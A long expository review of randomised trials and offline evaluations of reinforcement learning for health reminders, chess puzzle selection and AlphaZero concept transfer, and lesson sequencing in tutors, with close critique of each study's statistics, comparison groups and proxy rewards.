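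The designers started with little data, from an earlier study that followed 32 people for 28 days (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, 2022). They therefore used one linear model for all the patients and updated it weekly with everyone's data, which makes the advice less personal but reduces the noise. When Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial, this choice made very little difference. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with a separate model for each patient.

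The program learned that a prompt helped in the evening if the patient had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that a prompt didn't help in the morning if the patient had been brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Patterns this clear did not appear in simulations where prompts had no effect in these situations. A third apparent pattern, about mornings after poor brushing, was probably due to chance.

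During the trial, the software that chose the prompts went down twice, affecting 23 patients the first time and 24 the second, and an engineering fault made seven patients' data unusable. To prepare for failures, the team sent each phone a schedule for the full 70 days every morning, so the app could follow an old schedule if a new one didn't arrive. Fixed backup rules like this also meant that nobody had to change the algorithm during the trial. Changing it would have made the results harder to interpret.

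These results show that the program learned something about when to send prompts, but we can't tell from them whether Oralytics improved brushing overall, because every participant received it (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024). Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis to a later paper and planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

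### Taking diabetes medicine

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which randomly assigned 60 people with type 2 diabetes to six months of daily texts chosen by a contextual bandit or to a control group that received no such texts. Everyone received electronic pill bottles, and the bandit's reward was the share of each day's doses the patient took. The bandit selected, for example, whether a text had a positive or negative tone, mentioned loved ones, or reported how often the patient had taken the pills in the past week.

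Patients who received the texts took 74.3 per cent of their doses, compared with 67.7 per cent in the control group. Adjusting for differences between the groups doubled this gap from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 27.1, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Pill-taking also varied between patients more than twice as much as the researchers had assumed when they chose the trial's size.

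Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from learning, because an ordinary daily reminder might have worked as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues deliberately left out a group with generic texts and acknowledge that they can't measure how much personalisation added. In an exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 patients in the texting group responded equally well to every type of message, which would leave little to personalise. A follow-up trial, described in Veeva's *refinement and adaption of reinforcement learning to personalize behavioral messaging*, compares personalised texts with untailored ones.

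REINFORCE also doesn't show whether the texts improved the patients' health. The trial's protocol, *REinforcement learning to improve non-adherence for diabetes treatments* by Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and Keller, included plans to measure HbA1c, the blood test for average glucose, but the 2024 paper reports only pill-taking. It cites an earlier trial with 27 diabetes patients, in which RL messages led to more physical activity and lower HbA1c than weekly texts that weren't personalised. That trial was very small, though, and its RL program chose a suggestion every day, so message frequency may explain part of the difference.

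### Walking trials with random messages

A comparison with random messages is a better test of learning, because both groups receive texts from the same collection. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a trial, called DIAMANTE, with people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received texts chosen by Thompson sampling, another received random texts, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. The analysis covered 168 people over 24 weeks. The model's estimates of their daily steps were:

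| Group | At the start | After 24 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3,197 | 3,803 | +19% |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 3,757 | +1.6% |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 | +3.9% |

The increase was significantly faster with Thompson sampling, but by the end this group was walking only 46 more steps a day than the random group. On the first day it had averaged 2,277 steps, about 1,200 fewer than the random group, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal after an unusually low start.

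The Thompson sampling group also got more texts. Both programs could skip the motivational message, and the random program did so 24.3 per cent of the time, against 9.3 per cent for Thompson sampling. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effect of better messages from the effect of more messages.

PEARL, a much larger trial by Google, avoided this problem by sending one message a day in all three of its messaging groups. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to messages chosen by RL, random messages, messages based on a survey about what stopped them from exercising, or no messages. The RL program chose among six themes and two times of day. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's usual level. With thousands of users, the team could replace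 a linear formula with decision trees, which it retrained weekly on the whole group's data.

The extra daily steps in the RL group, compared with each of the others, were:

| Comparison group | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Survey-based messages | 238 | 135 |

All the differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen as the main test, only the difference from no messages was significant. The 95 per cent interval for the comparison with random messages was about −15 to 309 steps, so the result is compatible with either no benefit from learning or a modest one. An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking.

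The analysis also excluded 43 per cent of participants, many because they withdrew or recorded too few steps. Those who remained were mostly women, and all were volunteers who used Fitbits, so the results may not apply to other patients.

It isn't clear how much the program used what it had learned. By the paper's definition, it chose 70 or 80 per cent of messages at random to keep exploring, but the paper's next sentence implies the opposite. The features that most influenced its choices were the person's earlier step count, weight and age, which suggests that it mainly learned which messages suit different groups of people. Lee and colleagues think the benefit may have faded because the reward counted only the next day's steps and gave no credit for keeping people engaged.

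### Choosing whom to call

The Indian charity ARMMAN uses a related method to decide whom health workers should phone. It sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening, and it has too few staff to call them all. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a program that has chosen whom to call since April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

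SAHELI uses a *restless bandit*, which models each mother as a small MDP with two states, listening and not listening. The bandit is "restless" because a mother can move between these states even if nobody calls her. Suppose a call would raise one mother's chance of listening next week from 30 to 50 per cent and another's from 80 to 85. The first mother gets priority because the call raises her chance more, unless the effect on later weeks changes the order. The program learns these probabilities from past records, so it doesn't need to experiment on the mothers while it runs.

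In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, SAHELI reduced the loss of listeners by 32 per cent compared with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by only 5 per cent, but the difference between the two calling methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). A second trial, with 9,000 mothers in three equal groups, compared two ways of training the program. Training it to predict listening accurately reduced the loss by 10 per cent, while training it to make the decisions with the best estimated results reduced it by 31 per cent with the same number of calls.

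A later study tested whether the calls also changed what mothers did. Among those surveyed, 30.6 per cent of the mothers chosen for calls said they were still taking calcium after the birth, against 24.4 per cent of control-group mothers whom the program would have chosen but nobody called. This comparison supports the calls but can't show that SAHELI chose better than a simpler rule would have. It also relies on what the mothers reported, and only about half of those the researchers tried to reach completed the interview.

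### Short-term rewards and long games

These trials show that RL can learn from real patients without a simulator, at least when the actions are harmless and the response comes quickly. They provide much less evidence that the learning improves health. Except for the HbA1c result in the 27-patient trial, the results concern behaviour: taking pills, walking, brushing or listening. Zhao points out that improving such a short-term measure may not lead to lasting health. A missing response can also mean that a patient has stopped using the app, so a program that ignores missing data may overlook patients it isn't helping.

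The trials provide even less evidence about the methods that mastered board games. None of the programs plays against itself or searches through long sequences of moves. They share one idea with AlphaZero, whose search gives a bonus to moves it has seldom tried, but that idea came from earlier research on bandits. AlphaZero's main achievement was to connect a move with a result that might come a hundred moves later. The message programs mostly avoid the problem of delayed results by using rewards that arrive within minutes or a day.

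A program that learned directly from HbA1c would have to work out from very few test results which messages had helped. In a trial like REINFORCE, each patient would receive about 180 daily messages before a single test at the end of six months, and the program would have only about 30 results to learn from.

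## Teaching chess with a chess program and with players' records

Chess should be one of the easiest subjects for RL to teach. Its rules are exact, programs play it far better than any human, and websites hold billions of records of people practising. Puzzles also give quick feedback, because the student solves each one or fails within minutes. But a teacher has to know which position will help a particular student, which AlphaZero never needed to learn in order to play well.

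### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero's network

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. AlphaZero's network turns each position into lists of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in one of the layers they studied. They represented a concept as a set of weights v, one for each number in a layer's list z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present.

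They found the weights by comparing lines of play from AlphaZero's search. For each position, they took the line the search preferred and several worse ones, and looked for weights that satisfied

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) on the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so the second number may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to achieve. Many sets of weights would pass this test, so the method picks the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

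This produces many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and some that apply to only one position. To remove these two kinds, the team first checked whether a weaker program could learn each concept from examples. The weaker program was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Only 2.4 per cent of the candidates passed this check.

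The researchers checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in the network's numbers for grandmaster games, and again from patterns for AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. The check is indirect because it measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in those games.

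### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or explain the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
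|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines.

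The study had no control group of grandmasters. When the team trained the program that acted as a student, a concept's positions worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the players' improvement may have come from seeing any of AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for more complicated and less natural moves. The team assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, but each round had only four per concept, so one could easily have been harder than the other.

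The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is still more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

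The results are evidence that very strong players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. They don't show that the players won more games afterwards. RL produced AlphaZero's knowledge of chess but wasn't used to teach the players. The researchers decided which examples to show, how many, and in what order.

### Ordinary players and chess programs

Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only experts could pick up such ideas and that other players might need different teaching. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) supports this suspicion, finding that the lines chess programs recommend are often too complex for most players to use, especially non-experts. A move may be best only because of a reply ten moves later that a beginner would never find.

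Many players already study with chess programs. On the website Lichess, anyone can have a program review a finished game, rate every move and show the best alternative. Riedl and Bogert's *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) followed 52,000 players over more than five years. Those who asked for this feedback seemed to improve more, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation. This is another case of confounding, because keen players ask for more feedback and would have improved anyway.

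### Choosing puzzles from 1.5 billion attempts

Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a teaching policy from records of practice. Chess.com gave them 1.5 billion puzzle attempts from March 2021 to March 2022. The attempts came from 3.1 million users, about 490 each, and covered 441,113 different puzzles. In each puzzle, the player sees a position from a real game and has to find the best move or sequence of moves.

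Chess.com rates both players and puzzles. Normally, the site picks a puzzle at random from those within 200 points of the player's rating. After one failure, the range shifts to between 300 points below the player's rating and 100 above. After four failures in a row, it shifts to between 600 and 200 points below. The site therefore adjusts the difficulty without considering what a puzzle teaches.

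In the RL version, the state is the player's rating and recent history of puzzles and results, and the action is the next puzzle. The reward is

r = (c/N) · exp(0.002 · (puzzle rating − user rating))

where N is the number of moves in the solution and c is the number the player got right. A player rated 800 who solves a puzzle rated 1,000 earns exp(0.4), or 1.49. Solving one rated 600 earns exp(−0.4), or 0.67. A player who finds half the moves of the harder puzzle earns 0.75, slightly more than for solving the easier one completely, and a player who finds none earns nothing.

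This seems to favour hard puzzles, but players fail them more often. Under the usual Elo formula for ratings, the chance of solving a puzzle that is d points harder than one's own rating is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). If we ignore partly correct answers, the expected rewards are:

| Puzzle's rating compared with the player's | Reward if solved | Chance of solving it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
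| 200 below | 0.67 | 76% | 0.51 |
| 110 below | 0.80 | 65% | 0.52 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 200 above | 1.49 | 24% | 0.36 |

The best choice on this basis is a puzzle rated about 110 points below the player, but it is barely better than one rated the same as the player. To earn much more, a policy has to find puzzles that suit a player better than their ratings suggest.

The program learned by imitating Chess.com's past choices. It estimated how much better or worse each choice had turned out than expected for that player, and gave the better ones more weight in training. This keeps the policy close to choices in the records, which limits offline RL's tendency to overrate untried actions. Nie and colleagues trained it on 90 per cent of the users and evaluated it on the rest.

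### A return that looks too high

The researchers evaluated the policy with importance sampling, and had one advantage over those who study sepsis. Chess.com's administrators had told them the rule for choosing puzzles, so they didn't have to estimate the probability of each choice from the records. The estimated total reward over 32 puzzles, with 95 per cent intervals, was:

| Player's puzzle rating | Chess.com's rule | Learned policy |
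|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 ± 0.5 | 57.4 ± 1.5 |
| 600–1,000 | 19.5 ± 0.4 | 39.2 ± 2.9 |
| 1,000–1,500 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 16.0 ± 1.4 |
| Above 1,500 | 13.5 ± 0.2 | 13.6 ± 0.9 |

The policy appears to more than triple the reward for the weakest players and double it for the next-weakest group, but there is no clear gain for players rated above 1,000. Nie and colleagues suggest that the choice of puzzle matters more for beginners.

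The estimate of 57.4 for the weakest players is hard to believe. If Chess.com followed its rule, no puzzle in the records was more than 200 points above the player, so no attempt earned more than 1.49. A player who solved 32 puzzles at that limit without a mistake would earn only 47.7. Importance weights should average about 1, and weights with that average can't push an estimate above the highest possible total, so the weights have probably inflated this one.

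Nie and colleagues also had to simplify the method. Multiplying together the probability ratios for every choice, as the sepsis studies did, would make the estimate useless over 32 puzzles, and a training sequence has 256. They instead weighted each reward only by the ratio for that puzzle, and kept every ratio between 0.1 and 10. The reward for a puzzle that the new policy was 200 times as likely as Chess.com to choose therefore had a weight of 10, and the reward for a puzzle it would never choose still had a weight of 0.1.

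The researchers acknowledge that this one-step approximation accepts some bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. In teaching, the bias affects what they want to measure, which is how much students learn from the puzzles. Suppose the new policy's first ten puzzles would teach a beginner to spot forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and this would help with the eleventh. The records show only how beginners did on the eleventh puzzle after the ten that Chess.com had chosen. Because the approximation drops the weights for those earlier puzzles, it assumes that the new policy's students would reach the eleventh with the same skills as the recorded players. The estimate can show that the policy picks puzzles on which players score well, but not that the earlier puzzles taught them anything.

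### Language models as judges

Nie and colleagues also compared the puzzles themselves. Eight strong players, including two grandmasters, each rated 30 puzzles on qualities such as how enjoyable they were and how much calculation they required. This took each expert about an hour and a half, so the researchers used language models to judge a larger set. They built one judge to imitate each expert, using the 12 puzzles that all eight had rated. They used half of these as possible examples for the model and half to check its judgments.

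The judges rated puzzles for 200 users on a 100-point scale. The learned policy's puzzles scored 70.3 for fun, against 65.6 for Chess.com's, and the judges rated them slightly harder for the intended player. Both differences were statistically significant. Overall quality rose only from 69.8 to 71.3, which could be chance, and informativeness (whether the solution follows the most instructive line) didn't change. A judge calibrated on so few examples may not match its expert's taste, and the researchers treat these results as preliminary.

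No player has yet learned chess from this policy. The researchers write that a randomised trial would be ideal, but that recruiting enough players would be hard and detecting a difference might take a long time. Chess.com could make such a trial much easier by randomly assigning some of its users to the new policy.

### Solving puzzles and learning chess

AlphaZero's reward was exactly what its designers wanted, because the rules of chess define a win. A program that teaches chess has to reward a stand-in for learning, since those rules don't define what it means for a student to have learned something. Nie and colleagues' reward measures how well someone currently solves puzzles.

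The reward is a reasonable stand-in for improvement, because someone who keeps solving puzzles above their rating will raise that rating. In the records for the weakest players, those whose rating rose by more than 50 points over a sequence earned a reward of 17.7 under Chess.com's rule, compared with 14.3 for the others. But the reward depends on how hard a puzzle is relative to the player's current rating, so a player who improves from 800 to 1,000 earns 1.00 for a puzzle that would have earned 1.49 before. A player who stays at 800 earns as much as one who improves if both solve the same share of puzzles matched to their ratings.

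The policy could also raise the reward by finding puzzles that are rated harder than they are. One expert complained that a Chess.com puzzle was "easy to guess" without fully understanding or calculating the solution. If beginners often guess the solution to a puzzle with a high rating, the policy earns a large reward for it but teaches them little.

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani showed how much success during practice can differ from learning. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, their randomised trial offered 12 weeks of online training to 216 chess-club members, about half of them 18 or younger. Everyone played against a chess program set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all the students received alerts when a position offered an important opportunity, and feedback after their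 move. Half also had a button that revealed the best move.

Students who could press a button for AI help on demand played better in training but learned less. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that their performance without help improved by 30 per cent over the 12 weeks, against 64 per cent for the others. They pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games, so part of the gap may come from less practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap persisted in tests weeks later. An RL program rewarded for the quality of students' moves during training would have learned to reveal more moves, and students would have learned less as a result.

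Nie and colleagues' policy gives no hints, so it can't fail in exactly this way. But *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites other research which found that practice that takes more effort can lower performance at first and still improve long-term memory and the ability to apply a skill to new problems. A reward for immediate success would discourage such practice.

Other teaching programs use different stand-ins for learning. The program in *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) receives no reward when a student answers wrongly and a larger reward when the student answers a harder question correctly. According to the paper, this keeps students at the limit of their ability but doesn't directly measure learning gains. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) combines success on a second attempt at a question with performance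 over the whole practice session, so the tutor is rewarded partly for help that carries over to other questions.

*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) comes closer to measuring learning. Its reward is based mainly on how much a student improves between a test before the lesson and one after it. But each student provides only one such result, whereas the average Chess.com user provided 490 puzzle results in a year. A test straight after the lesson also can't measure what the student will remember months later.

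## Trials of reinforcement learning for ordering lessons

Researchers began trying to calculate which lesson or exercise a student should get next in the early 1960s, more than half a century before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In 1960, Ronald Howard published one of the founding books on Markov decision processes and wrote a two-page paper suggesting that computers could choose the order of instruction for each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood developed the idea in a 1962 dissertation and tried the resulting teaching machine on students.

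Smallwood's student Edward Sondik then worked out how to plan when the true state is hidden, as in the POMDP of the blood pressure clinic. According to *Where's The Reward?*, Doroudi's talk on the history and results of RL for ordering lessons, Sondik wrote that Smallwood's results on teaching had prompted the research. So some of the mathematics now used to plan treatment came from work on teaching, not games.

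In 1974, the psychologist Patrick Suppes predicted "increasingly sophisticated theories of instruction in the near future", but the research almost stopped for 25 years. Howard's group went back to other problems, and Richard Atkinson, the leading psychologist in the field, left research in 1975. Interest returned in the 2000s with computer tutors, and again in the 2010s with large online courses and deep RL.

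### Models of what a student knows

Atkinson taught students German vocabulary with a model in which each word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. A student answers correctly unless the word is unlearned. Only a temporarily learned word can slip back to unlearned while the student practises other words. The program's reward is the number of words permanently learned at the end, as measured by a delayed test.

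The program can't see these states, so it keeps a probability for each. Suppose that one round of practice makes an unlearned word permanent 10 per cent of the time and a temporarily learned word permanent 30 per cent of the time. For three invented words, the program calculates:

| Word | Unlearned | Temporarily learned | Permanently learned | Chance that practice makes it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
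| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 21% |
| C | 5% | 25% | 70% | 8% |

It picks word B, which the student has probably met but may soon forget. The student probably hasn't learned word A yet and is unlikely to forget word C. Atkinson's program looked only one step ahead because planning a whole course was too hard to compute. Its students still did 108 per cent better than students who saw the words in random order. Students who chose their own words did 53 per cent better than the random-order group.

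*Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, is simpler and much more common in computer tutors. Each skill is either known or unknown. A student who knows the skill sometimes slips, and one who doesn't sometimes guesses correctly. If P is the probability that the student knows the skill, then after a correct answer it becomes

P(known | correct) = P · (1 − slip) / [ P · (1 − slip) + (1 − P) · guess ]

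Suppose a tutor estimates a 40 per cent chance that a girl can add fractions. Students who have the skill slip 10 per cent of the time, and those who lack it guess correctly 20 per cent of the time. If she gets an exercise right, the estimate rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75 per cent. She may also have learned the skill from the exercise. If an exercise teaches it to 20 per cent of those who lack it, the tutor adds a fifth of the remaining 25 per cent, which brings the estimate to 80 per cent. After a wrong answer, the estimate would have fallen to 26 per cent, including the same allowance for learning.

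Tutors often keep setting exercises on a skill until the estimate passes 95 per cent. A second correct answer would raise the girl's estimate to 96 per cent, and the tutor would move on. In the standard model, a known skill is never forgotten, so there is no reason to return to fractions in the spring.

Researchers still build on these ideas. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in Taipei high schools, where the program planned with a POMDP for each student and module.

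### Results by type of material

Doroudi counted 27 studies that compared an RL-chosen order with another order on real learners. In 2019, Doroudi and two colleagues published a fuller review of 41 studies from 34 papers. It defined RL broadly, including bandits and programs that look only one step ahead. In 21 studies, at least one RL policy did significantly better than every alternative. In four, only the weaker students benefited, and in another four, RL beat some alternatives but not all. Ten found no significant difference, and RL did worse in one.

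These figures add up to 40, and at one point the review gives the total as 36, so the success rate could be anywhere from 51 to 58 per cent. It differs much more between types of material:

| What the program chose | Studies in which RL beat every alternative |
|---|---|
| Which flashcard to show next | 11 of 14 |
| Which example of a concept to show | Most |
| Which topic to teach, when topics build on each other | None |
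| Which kind of activity to use for a fixed topic | 4 of 10, and 4 more for weaker students only |
| Activities for other goals, such as faster work | 2 of 2 |

In a typical concept study, the student sees numbers that belong to a hidden category. After 3, 7 and 11, "odd numbers" is a reasonable guess. If the student then learns that 9 doesn't belong, that suggests prime numbers instead, so one well-chosen example can make many others unnecessary. The program may also give a quiz only to find out what the student believes.

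Min Chi and colleagues ran several of the studies on choosing between kinds of activity. In their early work, a physics tutoring program decided at each step whether to tell the student the answer or ask for it. Later, in a university course on discrete mathematics, their programs chose between showing a worked example and setting a problem. Many of these studies found a benefit only for weaker students, who had more to gain. The studies usually compared RL with a random mix of the two activities, which is a reasonable way to teach because both help. But psychologists had already found that beginners learn more from worked examples and advanced students learn more from solving problems. A program that began with examples and moved on to problems would have been a stronger comparison, and a school could use it without RL.

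RL's lack of an advantage for connected topics matters most for schools, because subjects like mathematics consist largely of such topics. Classroom results were also weak. Of 15 studies, three found a clear advantage for RL and four found one only for weaker students.

### Why flashcards worked best

Doroudi and colleagues argue that RL succeeded when psychological theory guided it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that people remember more when they spread out repetitions, and later psychologists turned this into models that predict when someone will forget a word. An RL program with such a model starts with most of the information it needs.

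The flashcard studies give this argument some support beyond the overall count. Two of the three that didn't favour RL used a model without forgetting, in which spacing out practice has no benefit. In the third, Atkinson's model, fitted to students' answers, lost to a later psychological method whose parameters the researchers had set by hand, so a better theory helped more there than fitting a model to data.

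But flashcards have other advantages that would help any method. Learning the German for "chair" has little effect on learning the German for "table", so a program can track each word separately. With 20 words and three states per word, it has 60 probabilities to track. If 20 mathematical skills depend on one another, it may have to consider all of the roughly one million combinations of known and unknown skills. The flashcard students were also mostly new to the material and learned it only from the program. Children in the studies of connected topics were presumably learning the same mathematics from their teachers, which makes it harder to estimate what they know and to measure the program's effect. The review can't separate these explanations, because the tasks with the best theories were also the simplest.

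Weak comparisons also explain part of the success. Of the 24 studies that the review counts as finding a benefit for all or for weaker students, 17 compared RL only with a random order or with other RL policies that nobody had shown to work. Only six of the 17 studies without a benefit used such weak comparisons. In some experiments, including one by Chi's group, the researchers designed the rival policy to teach badly. They wanted to learn whether the order mattered at all, but beating such a policy doesn't show that RL teaches better than a competent teacher.

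Publication bias could have raised the success rate further. The successful studies often reported effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for education. With 20 students in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will therefore show large effects even where the true effect is modest. The review looked for studies by following citations from one paper to the next, so it couldn't find experiments that were never written up.

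### A failed prediction for a fractions tutor

One of the failures in the review came from a trial that Doroudi and colleagues had run but not previously published. They write that they had doubted whether a null result on one tutor would interest other researchers.

Their program taught fractions to fourth and fifth graders and had 155 activities to choose from. A first experiment with several RL policies had found no benefit. For the second, the team used records from more than 1,300 children to build several different models of how students learn, and tested candidate policies on all of them to catch any that looked good only because of one model's mistakes. The chosen policy gave the quickest problems first and skipped those whose skills the child had probably mastered, according to Bayesian knowledge tracing. Most of the models predicted it would raise scores on the final test by at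 least one point out of 16.

In a test with 220 real children, those who followed the new policy scored 7.97 on average, compared with 8.12 for those who followed a simple sequence that cycled through three topics. The new policy's group improved more from the first test, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but the difference wasn't significant.

The team found a likely reason in the timing data. In the records, children had solved the "quick" problems quickly because they usually reached them after practising on many others. The problems took much longer when the new policy put them first. All the models wrongly assumed that a problem takes as long at the start of the course as at the end, and testing on several models protects only against errors that differ between them. The insulin controllers have the same weakness when researchers train and test them on virtual patients from one simulator.

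### Deep RL in a course for Amazon employees

*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (Bassen, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) tested a deep RL program that learned from students while scheduling their activities. The course covered basic linear algebra, took at most 90 minutes and was open to Amazon employees. It had 12 activities: a video, a written explanation, a worked example and a practice question for each of three skills. Learners took the same six-question test before and after the course.

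The state recorded each learner's answers on the first test, which activities they had completed and how they had done. After every activity, the program chose another or ended the course with the final test. Added up over the course, the reward was

R = 1 + (questions newly answered correctly) − 0.2 · (number of activities)

A learner who improves on three questions after four activities earns 1 + 3 − 0.8, or 3.2. One who improves on four questions after all 12 activities earns only 2.6. The program should therefore drop the other eight activities even if they would have helped the learner improve on one more question.

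The team trained the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). One network gives a probability for each activity, and another predicts the reward still to come. Their outputs resemble the two outputs of AlphaZero's network, but PPO does not use AlphaZero's search. When an activity leads to a better result than predicted, PPO makes it more likely. PPO also limits the size of each change, which keeps a few unusual learners from changing the policy drastically. If the limit is 20 per cent and the program chose an activity 10 per cent of the time, raising that share above 12 per cent brings no further benefit in that update.

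The team first tested the design on simulated learners. PPO began to improve after hundreds of steps, while Q-learning, the basis of the Atari programs, needed tens of thousands. The real course, with nearly two thousand learners, provided tens of thousands of steps in total, so much of the course might have passed before Q-learning began to improve.

The program then taught 1,830 people. Another 91 took all the activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 chose their own way through the course. The RL group had significantly larger gains on the test than the designer-order group, with fewer activities, and a similar share finished. Its gains were similar to those of the free-choice group, but it needed fewer activities and was more likely to finish. The least motivated people may have dropped out of the free-choice group, which would make that group's gains look better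 than they were.

The program's main achievement was to save time without lowering scores. As it gained experience, it cut the average number of activities from about ten to about four. Gains on the test stayed level throughout, and the first few hundred people, taught by a nearly untrained program, improved about as much as the last few hundred. So the program's advantage over the designer's order probably didn't come from learning a better order.

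Part of that saving came from personalisation, because the program assigned about 0.6 fewer activities for each extra question a learner had answered correctly at the start. But the last 200 learners were most likely to see the same four activities, including the video that defines a vector. A fixed course of those four might have worked as well, but Bassen and colleagues didn't test one. Not everyone liked the shorter course, and one learner asked, "were there only two short videos?"

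On the learning platform Korbit, a contextual bandit, which is a simpler form of RL, chose the order of written exercises within a topic. *Raising Student Completion Rates with Adaptive Curriculum and Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports a randomised trial in which more students completed their work with the bandit than with the alternatives. Completion is easy to measure and valuable to a company that sells courses, but a program could raise it by choosing easier exercises.

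### A tutor that chooses how to respond

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Sherry Ruan, Allen Nie and colleagues used PPO to choose replies to children's messages rather than the order of tasks. Children aged about 9 to 12 worked through six tasks in a fixed order, as part of a story about the volume of a box of chocolates. When a child wrote a message, the program gave a direct hint, asked a guiding question, offered encouragement or replied with a smiley face.

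The reward included the child's improvement between the two tests, 0.1 points each time the child marked a reply as helpful, and a tiny penalty for each hint. If the child quit, the program lost eight points, the test's maximum score. The comparison group did the same mathematics without the story or the tutor.

For the second study, the researchers stopped the program from learning and used a fixed policy that imitated the average of its behaviour in the first. They recruited children from areas with lower incomes, so this was also a test of whether the policy would transfer to a different population. Average scores out of eight were:

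| | First study: no tutor (68 children) | First study: RL tutor (258) | Second study: no tutor (18) | Second study: RL tutor (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.46 | 4.87 | 4.06 | 3.41 |
| After | 5.89 | 5.72 | 3.83 | 4.12 |
| Improvement | 0.44 | 0.84 | −0.22 | 0.70 |

The children taught by the tutor improved more both times, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.2 and 0.28). They had also started with lower scores, which left them more room to improve. When the researchers measured improvement as a share of the points still available, the groups again didn't differ significantly.

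The claim in the paper's title rests on children who scored two or less at the start. With the tutor, they gained about two points in each study, more than doubling their scores. In the second study, the difference from the comparison group had a p-value of 0.013, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only seven children with the tutor and about five without it had started that low. Even if the benefit is real, it may come from having any tutor. To attribute the benefit to RL, the researchers would need another group whose tutor picked from the same four responses at random.

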